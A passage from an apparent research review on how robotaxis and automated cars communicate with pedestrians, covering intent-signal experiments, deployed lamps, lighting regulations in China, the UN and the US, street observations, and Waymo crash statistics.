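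Daylight causes problems, though no team has isolated its effect. In Virginia, 30 of the 40 sessions took place on sunny or mostly sunny days, and some participants said that the sun made the lights hard to see and that thin bars blended into the car. In California, sunlight overexposed the eye-tracking cameras, and the researchers had to discard the gaze data of eight of the ten participants in the main study. However, all the German participants confirmed that they could see both light patterns from 37.5 m, and the Spanish team found its strip visible enough in summer sun. Poor visibility may therefore better explain why untrained people overlook a display than why people who know where to look ignore it. The bright, dry weather in Nottingham could have hidden the displays, but many people there may never have looked for one.

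Explaining the signal in advance seems to matter most. The clearest gains came where researchers had described the signal and had participants practise with it. In simulators, too, the directional light saved people almost three times as much time if they had first watched a video about it. In a BMW simulator study that Lau and colleagues cite, the type of signal made no difference to when people crossed, but instructions made them cross earlier. Some of the apparent gap between simulator and road results therefore comes from whether participants knew the signal. The Californian text display is an exception. Participants understood its word STOPPING in 90% of trials, so misunderstanding cannot explain why the display failed to speed them up.

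Who has priority at the crossing might also matter, because a signal should help most where the car does not have to stop. Lau and colleagues tested that situation and found a large effect, but Loew and colleagues found that pedestrians crossed earlier even where they had priority. The two trials differ in too many ways to settle the question.

A better test would keep the light, the braking and the people the same and change only the setting. Fuest and colleagues' comparison came close, but it covered driving styles without displays and used different people for each method. Izquierdo and colleagues suggest repeating their trial in virtual reality, which would let them measure the gap between the two settings among people who have already encountered the real car. Such a comparison should include people who have had no explanation, since a driverless car will usually meet people like them.

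## Signals fitted to driverless cars and the rules on them

Some companies that run driverless cars on public streets put a display on the roof, while others use only ordinary lamps. The law also limits their choice, because governments were regulating exterior lamps long before driverless cars existed.

### What companies have put on the road

*AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (Jamthe, 2018) described Drive.ai's robotaxis in Dallas, which had LED screens on their sides that displayed English text. Ford's test cars had a screen above the windshield that blinked in different ways. Waymo had fitted no signal of intent and was working on software that could cope with unpredictable pedestrians. Drive.ai closed in 2019, so the disappearance of its screens is not evidence about whether they worked.

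Waymo has since added signals one at a time. According to Tran and colleagues, in 2020 it put an LED dome on the roof that displayed an identifier to help riders find their car. In 2023 it began using the dome to signal to other people on the road. Maruccia's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes moving grey and white rectangles that mean the car is yielding, and a yellow pedestrian symbol that means someone is crossing. The yellow symbol is most useful to a driver behind, who may not be able to see past the car. Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* describes another icon, which shows a person getting in or out to warn cyclists that a door might open. Waymo's cars also play a melody that helps riders with low vision find them, and since 2025 they have beeped when reversing, as the law requires.

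Waymo has published little about whether these signals work on pedestrians. *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* states that the dome "informs pedestrians that we're yielding to them", but gives no figures on whether they notice the symbol, understand it or cross differently because of it. Waymo's studies of the door warnings used employees and selected riders, who were inside the car. More than a year after Waymo announced the yielding symbol, Geoffrey Fowler still couldn't tell which of its cars would stop for him, so either the symbol wasn't lit or it didn't help him much. Waymo could test the symbol more easily than any university, because its cars already track the pedestrians around them. It could switch the symbol off at random in part of the fleet and compare when people step out.

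Other operators have fitted fewer signals. Zoox, which builds its own robotaxi, uses coloured lights and ordinary blinkers. Baidu and Pony.ai in China rely mainly on how their cars move, and WeRide uses a conventional horn as local drivers do. Tran and colleagues don't mention Tesla in their account of deployed signals, and they warn that they covered only English-language research and that Chinese practice is poorly documented. Smith's *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* includes a photograph of a Chinese robotaxi with blue-green lamps at the top corners of its rear window, so at least some cars there are marked.

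Mercedes-Benz fits turquoise marker lamps to cars that people also drive themselves. According to the company's announcement, its permits allow it to test the lamps on California freeways and to sell cars with them in Nevada, starting with 2026 EQS and S-Class models that have its Drive Pilot system. The California lamps are there for other drivers and the police, since pedestrians don't walk on freeways. Carscoops reports that Mercedes chose turquoise because it doesn't clash with brake lights, traffic signals or emergency vehicles, and that General Motors plans to use the same colour on the Escalade IQ.

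### Rules on showing that a car is automated

Nevada officials were debating a marker lamp for self-driving cars in 2011, when they drafted the state's first rules on automated driving. Bruce Breslow, the director of motor vehicles, called it the "Bresbulb". The main technical description today is J3134, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp*, which the engineering society SAE International first issued in 2019 and most recently revised in 2025. It covers how the lamps should perform and when they should switch on, but it is a recommended practice that companies don't have to follow.

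The lamp matters most on a car with a person in the driver's seat. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, software steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road. At Level 3, the person may look away until the car prompts them to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 no one ever has to take over. A police officer who sees someone asleep at the wheel needs to know which kind of car it is. Smith, a law professor, found turquoise lamps on several Level 2 cars in a Chinese shopping mall and warned that the colour becomes useless once cars that can't drive themselves display it.

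Tran and colleagues list Singapore's 2024 rules on autonomous vehicle trials as requiring distinctive lighting that shows when a car is in automated mode, but elsewhere they write only that the authorities can impose such requirements. Singapore was the only country in their collection with an enacted rule of this kind.

Driving Vision News, a trade publication on vehicle lighting, reported that Chinese officials had removed a turquoise automated-driving lamp from the final text of the 2024 lamp standard because they had not reached consensus. Carmakers had been fitting blue lights to Level 2 cars since Li Auto introduced them in 2022. Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry banned the lights on new vehicles in July 2026. The existing standard allows only white, red, yellow and amber signal lamps. A state-affiliated standards institute added that the blue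 lights caused glare at night, and that other drivers were more likely to cut in front of the marked cars or follow them closely.

Drivers had apparently worked out that the software would brake. *标准修订给车灯安全使用“划红线”* (岳, 2026), a China Quality News article, quotes a joke from owners' chat groups that anyone can cut in once the blue light is on. The game-of-chicken models predict that people will take advantage of any car they know will yield. The evidence is thin, consisting of the institute's statement, a carmaker's social media post and owners' complaints, and nobody has published counts. It also concerns drivers, not pedestrians. But a marker lamp on a Level 3 car would encourage other drivers to cut in for the same reason.

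In October 2026 the ministry published a draft standard that would bring the lamp back for fewer cars. Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026) reports that blue-green marker lamps would be optional on cars with Level 3 automation or higher and banned on all others. The lamps would turn on and off automatically with the system, and drivers would have no switch. The ministry is taking comments until 19 December 2026 and proposes a start date of 1 January 2028.

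The United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for Europe, Japan and many other countries is working on a similar regulation. *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a June draft by GTB, an international group of lighting experts, would have made front and rear lamps mandatory on automated vehicles. It set the front lamps at 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 at night, which would address the kind of glare that Chinese drivers complained about. By September, GTB had a version that sets requirements only for vehicles that have the lamps, with a tentative clause that lets countries prohibit the lamps.

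When the UN lighting group met in October 2026, Japan wanted to finish the draft quickly, but the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The group will return to the draft at its next session. Chinese experts chose blue-green partly to match international rules, so they may be matching a colour that the UN has not settled on. One proposal from the head of the drafting team would have the lamps work automatically in countries that require them and stay dark in countries that prohibit them.

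### Rules on showing what the car will do

Singapore's rule and the Chinese and UN drafts concern the car's status, and none would require a car to show that it is yielding. A separate UN forum on road traffic safety recommends that Level 4 and 5 vehicles give other road users enough information about "their status and intention", but the recommendation is not binding. The practical question for intent signals is therefore which ones companies are allowed to add.

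In the United States, the main limit on new signals is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108 (FMVSS 108). It sets the colours of the lamps that every car must have and forbids any additional lamp that "impairs the effectiveness" of the required ones. A company can still add a signal, but it has to be confident that the light won't distract from a brake lamp or turn signal. Smith describes safety regulators in the major markets as generally sceptical of new external indicators.

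The UN rules are tighter. Regulation 48 lists the lamps that a car may have, and Driving Vision News (2025) reports a proposal to explicitly prohibit any unlisted lamp on a car seeking approval. The carmakers' association asked for several exceptions, and the experts had not decided by the end of 2025. Regulation 149 allows headlamps to project only white symbols onto the road. The green and red crosswalks that Tran, Parker and colleagues projected in virtual reality would therefore break this rule. China's 2024 standard is looser and allows road projection without a restricted list of symbols.

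China's October draft is stricter about what lamps may display. *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, reports that the draft would bar lamps from showing text, except in an illuminated badge, or forming human or animal faces with expressions. A lamp could not display SLOWING or a smile, for example. The draft would also forbid a car on a public road to light any undefined lamp while its automated system is off. As reported, that clause doesn't cover a car whose system is on, so an abstract yielding light on a robotaxi might still be legal, depending on the final wording.

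In 2025 the China Society of Automotive Engineers circulated *汽车外部智能交互式显示信号*, a draft on interactive displays on the outside of cars, with requirements for their size and for what happens when they fail. Huawei, several lamp makers and Volkswagen's joint venture with SAIC helped write it.

The international guidance on signaling intent is voluntary. ISO/PAS 23735:2025 advises on the design of visual signals for Level 4 and 5 vehicles that have no manual mode. According to BSI's *Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication from automated vehicles*, it covers cars, trucks and buses, and assumes that they will have a distinctive design. That assumption suits a purpose-built robotaxi better than a Jaguar with sensors on its roof, and the guidance excludes Mercedes's cars.

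### From many concepts to a few lamps

Tran and colleagues describe the history of these signals as a funnel that starts with 620 publications, seven patents and 29 concepts for passenger cars. Google filed the first patent in 2013. A General Motors patent covers how a car might respond to people who harass it, starting with lights and sounds and escalating to a change of route or a call to the authorities. Among the concept cars, Audi's spelled out "Stop!" to pedestrians with a laser, Jaguar's had eyes, and Volvo's aimed directional sound at people. The next stage is ten deployments on passenger cars and four on delivery robots, and the last is rules about lamps, colours and automated status. Tran and colleagues see this narrowing as healthy because it removes ideas that are impractical or unsafe on the road.

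Some drop-off between stages would occur in any industry, because a drawing costs less than a product. The makeup of the collection also narrows the last stage, since most of its rules are lighting rules, which can only permit or forbid lamps. Waymo, the operator with the best-documented signals, has moved in the opposite direction, from an identifier in 2020 to a set of symbols and sounds.

If evidence had done the filtering, the signals that survived would be the ones that did best with people. The match is partial.

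| Signal | What experiments found | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
| Steady lamp showing automation | Nobody crossed sooner, and people felt slightly less safe | Singapore's rule calls for it, and the UN and Chinese drafts describe it |
| Pulsing light showing yielding | People who knew its meaning crossed sooner, but also stepped out when it was false | The UN marker-lamp proposals leave no room for pulsing |
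| Words | People understood them best, if they read the language | China's draft bars them on lamps |
| Eyes and faces | People found them confusing or ranked them low | China's draft bars faces with expressions |
| Projection on the road | People felt safer, but a red crosswalk confused some | The UN allows white symbols only, and China allows more |

Law and evidence agree most clearly on displays that show faces and conflict most clearly on those that show words, though regulators reasonably worry about drivers reading text in traffic.

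If the marker lamp is meant to help people cross, it fits the evidence worst. *自動運転車と周囲交通参加者のコミュニケーション* (大門, 2022) summarises experiments at Keio University in Japan that compared the messages "After you", "I'll stop" and "Automated driving". The first two helped people decide sooner when a car was slowing gently. "Automated driving" did not, and it made people less likely to see that the car was giving way. 大門 suspects that this may last only while such cars are new. The messages about intent also led people to spend less time checking for oncoming cars, and one participant collided with an oncoming car in virtual reality.

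Regulators mostly want the marker lamp for other reasons, however. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a September proposal, lists social acceptance, traffic enforcement and the passage of emergency vehicles. It would have the lamp shine steadily. A status lamp also avoids the worst danger of an intent signal, which is wrongly telling a pedestrian that the car will stop. If a status lamp lights up by mistake, it misinforms people about who is driving. This is a good reason for caution about intent signals, and the experiments with false signals support it, but the older rules on colour and permitted lamps would have excluded most intent signals anyway.

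Regulators can extend existing law to cover a new signal that repeats an old one. Lamp makers want cars to project their turn signals onto the road, where a cyclist beside the car could see them. In April 2026, GTB gave the UN lighting group a survey and research from six countries, which it presented as proof that the projections improve safety without causing confusion (listed by GlobalAutoRegs). Representatives of pedestrians and cyclists still had concerns, and GlobalAutoRegs records no decision from that session. A proposal later that year would add the projections to Regulation 48 and define their patterns (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R48*, 2026).

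## Observation of people, drivers and robotaxis in traffic

Researchers who stood on street corners and counted how drivers signal found that they hardly ever use their horns or headlights to tell pedestrians what they are about to do. These counts are relevant to whether driverless cars need signals of their own. They also give a rough baseline for newer reports, mostly from journalists and residents, of how robotaxis behave around pedestrians.

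### Six crossings in three cities

In late 2017, observers watched pedestrians and cars meet at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich, mostly on roads with a 50 km/h limit. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) analysed 701 encounters in which a person and a car approached the same spot at about the same time. One observer watched the pedestrian, another watched the driver, and both described what they saw into a voice recorder.

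No driver sounded a horn, and two flashed their headlights. Of the 475 drivers with data on hand gestures, 19 (4%) made one. About 5% of pedestrians also gestured, and almost nine in ten looked toward the approaching car.

| Site | Who has priority | Encounters | Car slowed for the pedestrian | Car stopped for the pedestrian | Driver gestured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds intersection | Driver | 200 | 30% | 7% | 2% |
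| Athens intersection | Driver | 211 | 17% | 9% | 3% |
| Munich intersection | Driver | 107 | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| Munich traffic island | Driver | 87 | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| Munich, away from any crossing | Driver | 25 | 0% | 0% | No data |
| Munich zebra crossing | Pedestrian | 71 | 73% | 55% | 5% |

In *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, Dey and Terken (2017) concluded from video of busy traffic that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent" and that the way vehicles moved mattered more. Pedestrians' own accounts are mostly consistent with this. Lee and colleagues interviewed 144 people who had just crossed the road, and about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

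Lee and colleagues infer that driverless cars may have "limited requirement" for explicit signals on roads like these. That seems right for routine crossings, and it weakens the argument that a display has to replace something drivers do all the time. But the observers dropped eye contact from their checklist after a pilot because they couldn't be sure when it happened, and 27% of the people interviewed said they had used it to show that they wanted to cross. The team also avoided rush hour, and suggests that gestures may be more common on slower streets and in deadlocks. Even if drivers need to wave in only one of 25 encounters, the wave may still decide the outcome of that one. Drivers' habits also have no bearing on the "superhuman" argument for displays, because no driver has a lamp that signals a stop before the brakes engage.

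People evidently know the headlight flash well even though they don't see it often. In the Leeds simulator, people responded to it far more than to an unfamiliar light band, but at the Leeds intersection, observers saw one flash in 196 encounters.

In the same data, observers saw cars slow 180 times for the pedestrian they were watching, 177 times for other traffic and 23 times for a different pedestrian. Some cars may appear in more than one of these counts, but a light that came on with the brakes would have been wrong for the person at the curb about as often as it was right. The queue at the red light in the 2024 simulator experiment was therefore an ordinary situation, at least in Leeds, where cars slowed for traffic about twice as often as for the pedestrian.

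At most of the six sites, the majority of pedestrians slowed down or stopped before they crossed, including 66% at the zebra crossing, where they had priority. Standing still at the edge of the road is thus normal for someone who is about to cross, which complicates the use of forward motion as a sign of intent to cross, as in Waymo's software. At the Leeds and Athens intersections, almost 40% of pedestrians walked out without stopping, compared with 3% at the Munich intersection. Lee and colleagues mention culture as a possible reason for differences between cities, but the slow traffic in Leeds may explain part of this difference.

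The paper also suggests, less convincingly, that automated cars need not stop completely for pedestrians, since drivers slowed more often than they stopped. This would keep traffic moving, but people in Tian and colleagues' simulator often assumed that a slow car was giving way when it wasn't. A driver who slows and watches the pedestrian can still change the plan, and software would have to do that equally well before slowing could replace stopping.

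### A family at the curb

Barry Brown, a professor of human-computer interaction, has spent years studying traffic on video. In a 2023 paper listed in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024), he, Eric Laurier and Erik Vinkhuyzen examined how people coordinate on roads in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States. They describe five things that road users do with movement: leave gaps, change speed, take up a position, indicate and stop. By combining these, a driver can offer to let someone go, accept such an offer or show that they are in a hurry.

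Brown, Mathias Broth and Vinkhuyzen then studied self-driving cars. For *The Halting Problem*, they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from inside the cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023).

In one clip, a family of four stands at the curb of a residential street in the United States, wanting to cross where there is no crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down, which from a human driver would be an offer to let them go first. The two adults decline by waving the car on, but it stops right beside them for 11 seconds. The family could reasonably think that the car is waiting for them, so they begin to walk. The car starts moving, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. Someone in the back seat rolls down the window and yells, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

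Each of the car's movements was ordinary, since drivers slow down, stop and set off all the time. The problem was their order and timing, and the car's failure to act on the wave. Brown blames the software's failure to understand such signals. He may be right, but the video can't show why the car set off when it did. Its planner may have classed four people as not crossing because they were standing still, then set off just as they began to move.

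A display might not have helped. The word STOPPED would have been true for all 11 seconds and would probably have sent the family into the road sooner. A warning that the car was about to set off, like the blinking bar in the Virginia trial, might have kept them on the curb if they had known what it meant. The simpler fix is for the car to recognise a wave. Only about one pedestrian in 20 gestured in Lee and colleagues' counts, but at that rate a fleet of 1,000 cars with 50 encounters each per day would meet 2,500 gestures daily.

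In The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, Brown describes a wider tendency for these cars to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they perceive a problem. Engineers may consider stopping the safe choice when in doubt, but to people nearby a stopped car looks as if it is waiting for something, and they infer what from where it stopped and for how long. Brown's newer project in Stockholm focuses on this kind of timing. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he says drivers show their intentions by going "sometimes slowly and sometimes quickly".

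Video of this kind can't show how often such events happen, because people post rides in which something happened. The cars in these clips also ran software from 2023 or earlier. The clips are useful because they show sequences no experimenter had thought to script. In the simulator experiments, cars that yielded to pedestrians stayed put until the pedestrian had crossed. The closest match to the family's experience was the staged failure at a German bottleneck, where the automated car changed its manoeuvre after the driver had responded.

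Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no set response for as the company expands to 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, Woodard (2026) reported on a November 2026 video from San Francisco that showed a Waymo trying to get around police cars performing a traffic break. In a traffic break, police cars slow down and weave across the lanes to hold back everyone behind them. The police give this instruction almost entirely through motion, so a planner that detects only slow vehicles with a gap beside them would overtake.

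### The crosswalk in San Francisco

In a test at his own crosswalk, Geoffrey Fowler filmed more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to yield to pedestrians within a week, Ionescu notes. Waymo explained that its software predicts whether a person will really cross. Fowler called it "classic Silicon Valley hubris" to put that prediction ahead of a law that protects pedestrians. His objection holds even if the predictions are good, because a car that doesn't stop can deter a person from crossing and so help make the prediction come true.

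Fowler's test does not compare Waymos with human drivers. Pixel Envy points out that in his footage, many human drivers seem to have driven through the crosswalk too. If most people ignore that crosswalk, a Waymo that does the same is behaving as other road users expect, and the 35 mph road is partly at fault. Fowler suggested that cities add flashing lights and signs.

European figures give a rough idea of how often human drivers yield. At the Munich zebra crossing, 73% slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. Lee and colleagues cite a study in the Czech city of Olomouc in which 36% of drivers failed to yield at zebra crossings, so about 64% yielded. Fowler's Waymos stopped about 30% of the time, but his count was small. If six cars out of 20 stopped, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. Even the top of that range is below Olomouc's 64%, but European drivers on slower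 roads are a poor comparison for San Francisco drivers on Fowler's street.

Fowler also complained that a computer driver in California could not get a meaningful traffic ticket. California has since adopted rules that let police cite the companies that operate driverless cars, according to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026).

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Within a year of Fowler's column, other San Franciscans noticed that Waymos had become pushier. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, collected their accounts. A driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel. Others described one that pulled away from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it to avoid waiting its turn, and one that rolled through an intersection without fully stopping. Police in San Bruno pulled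 over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and an operator apologized through the car's speaker.

The change was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, he said. If a delivery truck is blocking a lane, for example, he said a human driver would cross the double yellow line to get around it, and now a Waymo will too. Waymo maintains that it designs the cars to respect the rules of the road and to come to a full stop.

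Ludwick's argument fits what Brown saw on video, since a car that hesitates when it has the right of way is hard for others to predict. The clearest case is the four-way stop. Bindley told NPR that Waymos used to let the other car go whenever two arrived together, and that a Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to take its turn (WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025)). Taking its turn makes the car more predictable and removes the reward for pushing in, which game theory predicts people will learn to exploit.

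Other parts of the new style make the cars harder to read. Both Bindley's article and her interview mention Waymos changing lanes without signalling. This saves no time and deprives other drivers of the one explicit signal they all understand. People also worry about the effect on pedestrians. When Marc Schreiber walked through a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, it began to accelerate as soon as he was clear of it. Human drivers do this constantly, but Schreiber said he was "taken off guard" and guessed that Waymo had changed the programming.

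Schreiber was surprised because he had learned how Waymos used to behave. No laboratory study could have shown this, because participants meet a car for an hour, or a few sessions at most, and its style stays the same. On the street, people build up expectations over months, and then a software update can change how every car in the fleet behaves, whereas human drivers in a city don't all change their habits at once. Pedestrians who had come to trust the old, deferential Waymos were briefly at greater risk than newcomers with no such expectations, though nobody has measured by how much. Waymo could reduce that risk by announcing such changes, or by introducing them gradually and on a few streets at a time.

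Wilkins objects in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that more human-like driving weakens the safety argument for robotaxis. The accounts in Bindley's article can't settle this, because they are a few stories from people who noticed something odd. Cossette Drossler, one of Bindley's interviewees, didn't want to sit behind a Waymo that stopped fully on an empty street, but she also didn't entirely trust the car to judge when rolling through was safe. She said she rolls through stops herself "only if it's safe".

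### People who get in the way on purpose

Some people obstruct robotaxis for reasons unrelated to crossing the road. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Community Disruption and Safety Incidents in the US* (2025) reports that in October 2025, residents of one San Francisco neighbourhood put out an orange cone with a sign because they were tired of Waymos' pointless detours and noise at night. A human driver could have read the sign and ignored the cone. The residents presumably expected the software to respond to the cone, and so used a road worker's signal to communicate with cars they couldn't reach any other way.

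This problem differs from the one Millard-Ball predicted, in which pedestrians step out because they know the car will stop. The evidence for his prediction in ordinary traffic still comes from the minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala and the Chinese drivers who cut in front of cars with blue lights. Bindley likens Waymo to a nice guy tired of people taking advantage of him, but her article contains no case of a pedestrian taking advantage of a Waymo car. People also give way to automated vehicles without being asked. Video from a self-driving shuttle trial in the Swiss town of Sion shows pedestrians stopping and stepping aside to let the shuttle pass. People may be more courteous to a shuttle that blocks a narrow street until someone moves than to a taxi with room to brake.

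### Close calls without a denominator

The largest collection of complaints comes from a 2026 CNN investigation, summarised by SFist. Reporters reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and social media videos, and found hundreds of incidents, including some in which Waymos allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians. Many came from San Francisco, where residents described close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

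Both can be true, and neither gives a rate. The hundreds of complaints are a minimum, since most people who jump back onto a curb don't file a report. The Frisc's *Cruise robotaxis were banned from SF streets* also shows how incidents can go unreported. City officials learned from social media about a video of a car from Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, accelerating toward two women and two children in a crosswalk, braking briefly and then swerving around them. Dividing complaints by rides would also be misleading, because a ride may pass no pedestrians or fifty.

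NBC Bay Area surveyed 30 school crossing guards at more than 20 San Francisco schools, and nearly a quarter said that a Waymo had almost hit them in the past year. That is only about seven people, but their job is to make cars stop at crosswalks, so they should be good judges of whether a car was going to stop. Interpreting the figure would require knowing how many of the 30 had a near miss with a human driver in the same year, and how many more human drivers than Waymos passed them.

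An Arizona bill would have required companies to report near misses to regulators, but it stalled, according to SFist. Only the companies have the data for a full count. Outsiders could still answer Fowler's question without that data. Two observers using Lee and colleagues' checklist could stand at his crosswalk and record whether each robotaxi and human-driven car yielded. If 64% of human drivers and 30% of Waymos yielded, about 30 cars of each kind would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

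They would have to repeat the count after each major software update and in other places. The reports of yielding, assertive driving and close calls all come from American cities. Chinese robotaxis communicate mostly by motion and horn, so pedestrians in China may be learning to expect quite different behavior from driverless cars.

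## Crash and incident records

Nobody can calculate a rate for the close calls in San Francisco, because nobody counted the cars that passed safely. Crash rates are easier to calculate, because American companies have to report crashes and one company also publishes its mileage. But crashes are much rarer than close calls, and the reports usually describe only what the car did.

### Where the records come from

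The Standing General Order, a rule from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies since 2021 to report crashes that involve automated driving. Until June 2025 the rule covered any physical contact, so companies had to report incidents such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers report much less. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of its own study.

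A raw count of reports makes robotaxis look worse than they are. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with a human driving or without a real crash, and two with missing accounts, leaving 736. They then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes for 159 incidents, or 22%.

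Companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage but most of its rivals don't, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Tesla also redacts its crash descriptions (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, 2026).

NHTSA can also open a defect investigation, which may end with the company filing a recall. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. Investigation documents are more useful than crash counts for judging predictability because they describe the behaviour that caused the problem.

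### Injuries to people on foot and on bicycles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of injury crashes its cars had over that distance, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
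|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The expected numbers come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report, then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also counts each vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. Counting each crash only once would make the human rate little more than half its proper size.

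An earlier Waymo release, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, reported five pedestrian-injury crashes and a 92% reduction. Two more crashes followed in roughly the next 100 million miles. Because the total is only seven, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 97%.

The choice of benchmark affects the estimated reduction in crashes more than chance does. Waymo's table implies that human drivers have about 0.34 crashes per million miles that injure a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues counted every police-reported pedestrian crash in the urban areas where Waymo drove, with or without an injury, and found 0.08 per million miles. At the rates they found, human drivers would have about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes in 271 million miles, compared with Waymo's 7 and 9. That would be a reduction of about 70% for pedestrians and a third for cyclists, though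 the cyclist figure could be due to chance.

This lower benchmark is probably too low. It covers whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk, and does not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark corrects for both problems, but the company made the corrections itself. The reduction in pedestrian injuries is large against either benchmark. The evidence is weaker for cyclists. Teoh and colleagues' comparison, based on three Waymo crashes with cyclists, found no clear difference from human drivers.

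### Objections to the comparison

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), published by Bloomberg in January, reported several researchers' doubts. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased analysis and lacked the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that anyone can download the data. Its author discloses that her wife works for Google, Waymo's sister company. Understanding AI's reporters check Waymo's classifications against the crash reports and have occasionally found errors. The Insurance Institute has since done an outside analysis with a different method and put Waymo's rate of crashes that people would report to the police 68% below that of human drivers.

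Koopman objected that many robotaxis travel empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt. He has a point about the overall injury figures, since 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis involved a car with nobody in it. The Argument answers that airbags also deploy in empty cars, and Waymo has 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle. The objection hardly matters for pedestrians, since an empty car can injure them just as badly.

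Liu also called the comparison with human driving unfair because Waymo drives mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this by leaving out freeways, but it doesn't match speed limits within a district. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower cars injure fewer pedestrians, so some of the benefit may come from the choice of streets.

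Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants to know how often remote staff step in. Waymo answers that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice, but that finding does not establish how often staff step in.

The objection most relevant to predictability comes from Koopman, who thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update because the new version may behave differently. Waymo made its cars more assertive during 2025, and pedestrian injuries didn't rise afterwards. At the earlier rate, Waymo would have had about three pedestrian-injury crashes in the first half of 2026. It had two, but these numbers are too small to show even a doubling of the risk.

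Critics and defenders agree that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided 127 million miles by two fatal crashes and got a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. The Argument points out that each of those crashes involved several vehicles, and that counting human drivers' crashes the same way gives one fatal crash per 56 million miles. Koopman divides each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo just under half a death. He thinks a clear comparison needs about two billion miles.

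Others think human drivers are too low a standard. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues also note that the human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it doesn't show how well a careful person could drive. Waymo uses simulations to compare its software with an attentive, sober driver, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

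### Cars that people hit from behind

The rate at which other drivers rear-end robotaxis is the closest measure of predictability in the crash counts. If robotaxis often braked unexpectedly, drivers would rear-end them more often than they rear-end ordinary cars. The same people follow both kinds of car, so a higher rate would point to something about the robotaxis, or about where and when they drive.

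In the institute's data, another vehicle ran into the back of a driverless Waymo in 13 two-vehicle crashes, or 0.26 per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 40% lower, but with so few crashes the true figure could lie between 65% lower and 3% higher. Waymos ran into the car ahead only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Waymos were the car in front in 13 of their 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, but that share is high only because they so rarely hit the car ahead.

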